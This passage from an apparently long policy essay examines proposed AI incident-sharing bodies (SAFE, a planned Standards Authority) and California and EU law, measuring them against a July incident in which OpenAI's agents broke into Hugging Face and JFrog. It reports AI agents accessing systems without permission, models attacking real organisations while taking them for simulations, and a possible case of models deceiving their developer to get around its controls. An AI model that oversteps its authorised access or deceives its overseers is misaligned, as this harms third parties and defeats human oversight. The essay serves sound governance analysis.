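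Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes what members would have to report, including an AI system entering someone else's system without permission, a breach of confidential information, an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised, and certain near misses. Members would also have to preserve evidence such as prompts, agent traces and credentials, which is close to the material Delangue wanted OpenAI to release. Incidents would have to be reported even if the target was mistaken for a simulation. That rule would cover the supposedly fictional exercises in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations.

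The deadlines can be tried out on the July breach. If the clock started on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, they would have fallen like this:

| Step | Draft deadline | Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | July 20 | Told Hugging Face that day, and was still notifying others on July 28 |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | July 24 | Nothing comparable is known |
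| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | August 19 | Short statement on July 21, full report on August 26 |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | October 18 | Described planned changes in the August report |

OpenAI did most of this without SAFE. The rule on near misses could have made more difference. OpenAI discovered on Sunday, July 5, that its agents controlled JFrog's software. If that counted as a near miss, a confidential report would have been due by Thursday, July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It seems optimistic to expect that SAFE's staff would have understood the report and alerted other members before the weekend, but even a later alert could have prompted other developers to check their own tests.

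Hugging Face would also have had a deadline, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. The company disclosed the intrusion on Thursday, July 16. That would be in time if it confirmed the intrusion on Monday and the 72 hours began then, but late if they began with the first alert on Saturday. A rule for hosts would have to specify whether the period starts at the first alert or at confirmation.

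SAFE's reportable events all involve an AI system doing something it shouldn't to a computer system or to data. A jailbreak that Anthropic finds in its own laboratory and that nobody has used doesn't look reportable, and neither does Google's finding about biological weapons. So of the three invented warnings, SAFE as drafted clearly covers only the break-in. Mistral would get help with jailbreaks only later, if SAFE published detection rules or reusable tests based on actual attacks.

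The draft offers no safe harbour, or legal protection, to a company that reports its own failure, so a confidential report made within four days of an incident could become evidence in a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. But companies that have already joined the Alliance are the least likely to object. OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important companies that have not joined, have more to fear from lawsuits over their agents than a security vendor does.

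Supporters often compare SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but SAFE offers no similar protection. A retired pilot argues in CircleID that the aviation system works because NASA runs it and is neither the regulator nor an airline. In SAFE, governments would be "non-controlling observers" of a system that companies built around themselves. The Linux Foundation would be a fairly neutral host, but it depends on member companies for support.

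As of late 2026, SAFE is still a proposal. The Alliance's website lists it as a current request for comments, and there appears to be no announcement that it has begun accepting reports.

### One exchange for everybody

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined, SAFE would come close to the broad exchange. THE Journal quotes a proposed membership that includes model developers, researchers, enterprise customers, standards organisations, and "evaluation, hosting, cloud, and tool providers". Yahoo learned of Heartbleed late because it lacked the right contacts. One list for everybody would prevent that sort of accident, because nobody would have to guess who needed a warning.

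A group of 120 firms would be a bad place to share Anthropic's jailbreak. Most recipients couldn't fix a model, and even if each firm were unlikely to leak, the chance that at least one would is uncomfortably high. Google would be unlikely to send anything precise about a dangerous ability to a group containing banks, software vendors and most of its competitors. That would leave vague notices, such as advice to test whether new models can help with biological weapons, which developers should be doing anyway.

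Sharing warnings widely is much more attractive when an attack is in progress. A server name or a malicious file's hash quickly loses its value, and almost any company can check its own logs for it. A leak also matters less, since the attacker already knows what it did. However, the attacker may read the warnings too and change its methods.

A broad exchange would probably develop tiers anyway. Once members have a few findings they don't want 120 companies to read, they will set up a smaller list, as Trident's manual suggests. Planning those lists openly, with written criteria, might be better than letting them form among people who already know each other. Mistral might not know that an informal list existed, and would find it hard to join.

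### The planned Standards Authority

The other new institution is a standards body planned by three closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and does not appear to have opened yet. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on September 15 that OpenAI had confirmed the work, and traced the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies intend to set it up without government oversight.

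The Authority's membership is undecided. The most detailed account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article on The Information's reporting. The organisers don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models. Those firms could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, with the Authority setting the threshold. Some people in the industry worry that this would become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say over the standards.

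That would leave Meta receiving warnings through the Forum but outside the Authority's first evaluations, while Mistral might have to follow standards it had no part in writing. Mistral could presumably refuse. The plan copies FINRA, a self-regulator that brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join, but Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

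The Authority wouldn't relay warnings, but its planned standard for incident reports could help outsiders if it specified whom a developer must notify. For example, it could require a developer whose agents have broken into a hosting platform to tell the platform within a day, or require anyone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model to tell that model's developer before telling other firms. Neither rule would give Mistral or Hugging Face membership in any group. There is no sign so far that the organisers are considering either rule.

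According to 李, someone who had worked on the Forum's projects doubted that bodies like this would solve the problem, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution mainly to respond to public worry about risks. That is a fair warning for all of these designs. The Alliance, SAFE, FLARE-AI and the planned Authority all date from the second half of 2026, and none has published an example of a warning that reached an open-weight developer in time to matter.

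### Whether the law fills the gap

Laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to tell the government. Requiring them to tell the affected firms could make some of this unnecessary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Open-weight developers above this threshold have the same duty as closed ones.

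The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's jailbreak wouldn't qualify when discovered. Google's test result wouldn't either, though a large developer must summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The July breach hurt nobody, but it might have counted under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, though only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

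Even a report of a clear case would not reach Hugging Face through this law. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state may share them with other parts of government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary. A platform could learn from it that an incident had occurred at an unnamed developer many months earlier.

The European Union's AI Act excuses many open-source models from its documentation requirements, but not those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The most capable open-weight models very probably exceed that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks, protect the model against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of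 two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

More importantly for warnings, a developer that loses the exemption must also keep up-to-date information on the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build it into their products. A newly discovered jailbreak is arguably a limitation, in which case Mistral would have to tell some of the people downstream. It is unclear whether the AI Office would read the law that way, or how quickly Mistral would have to tell them. Unlike the Forum's agreement, the Act at least provides for those companies' need to know.

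Both laws place these duties on developers, not on companies that only host other people's files, so Hugging Face has no duty to report under these provisions and no right to receive anything. People who make derivative models are mostly exempt too. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusal behavior takes a tiny fraction of that.

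American federal policy leaves open-weight developers even less certain. The government has a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release, but it hasn't published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval. The framework reportedly allows 30 days for review, which is an open-weight developer's last chance to change the model in response to a warning. During that time, a government tester who had seen a competitor's dangerous result could ask for the relevant check without revealing what prompted it.
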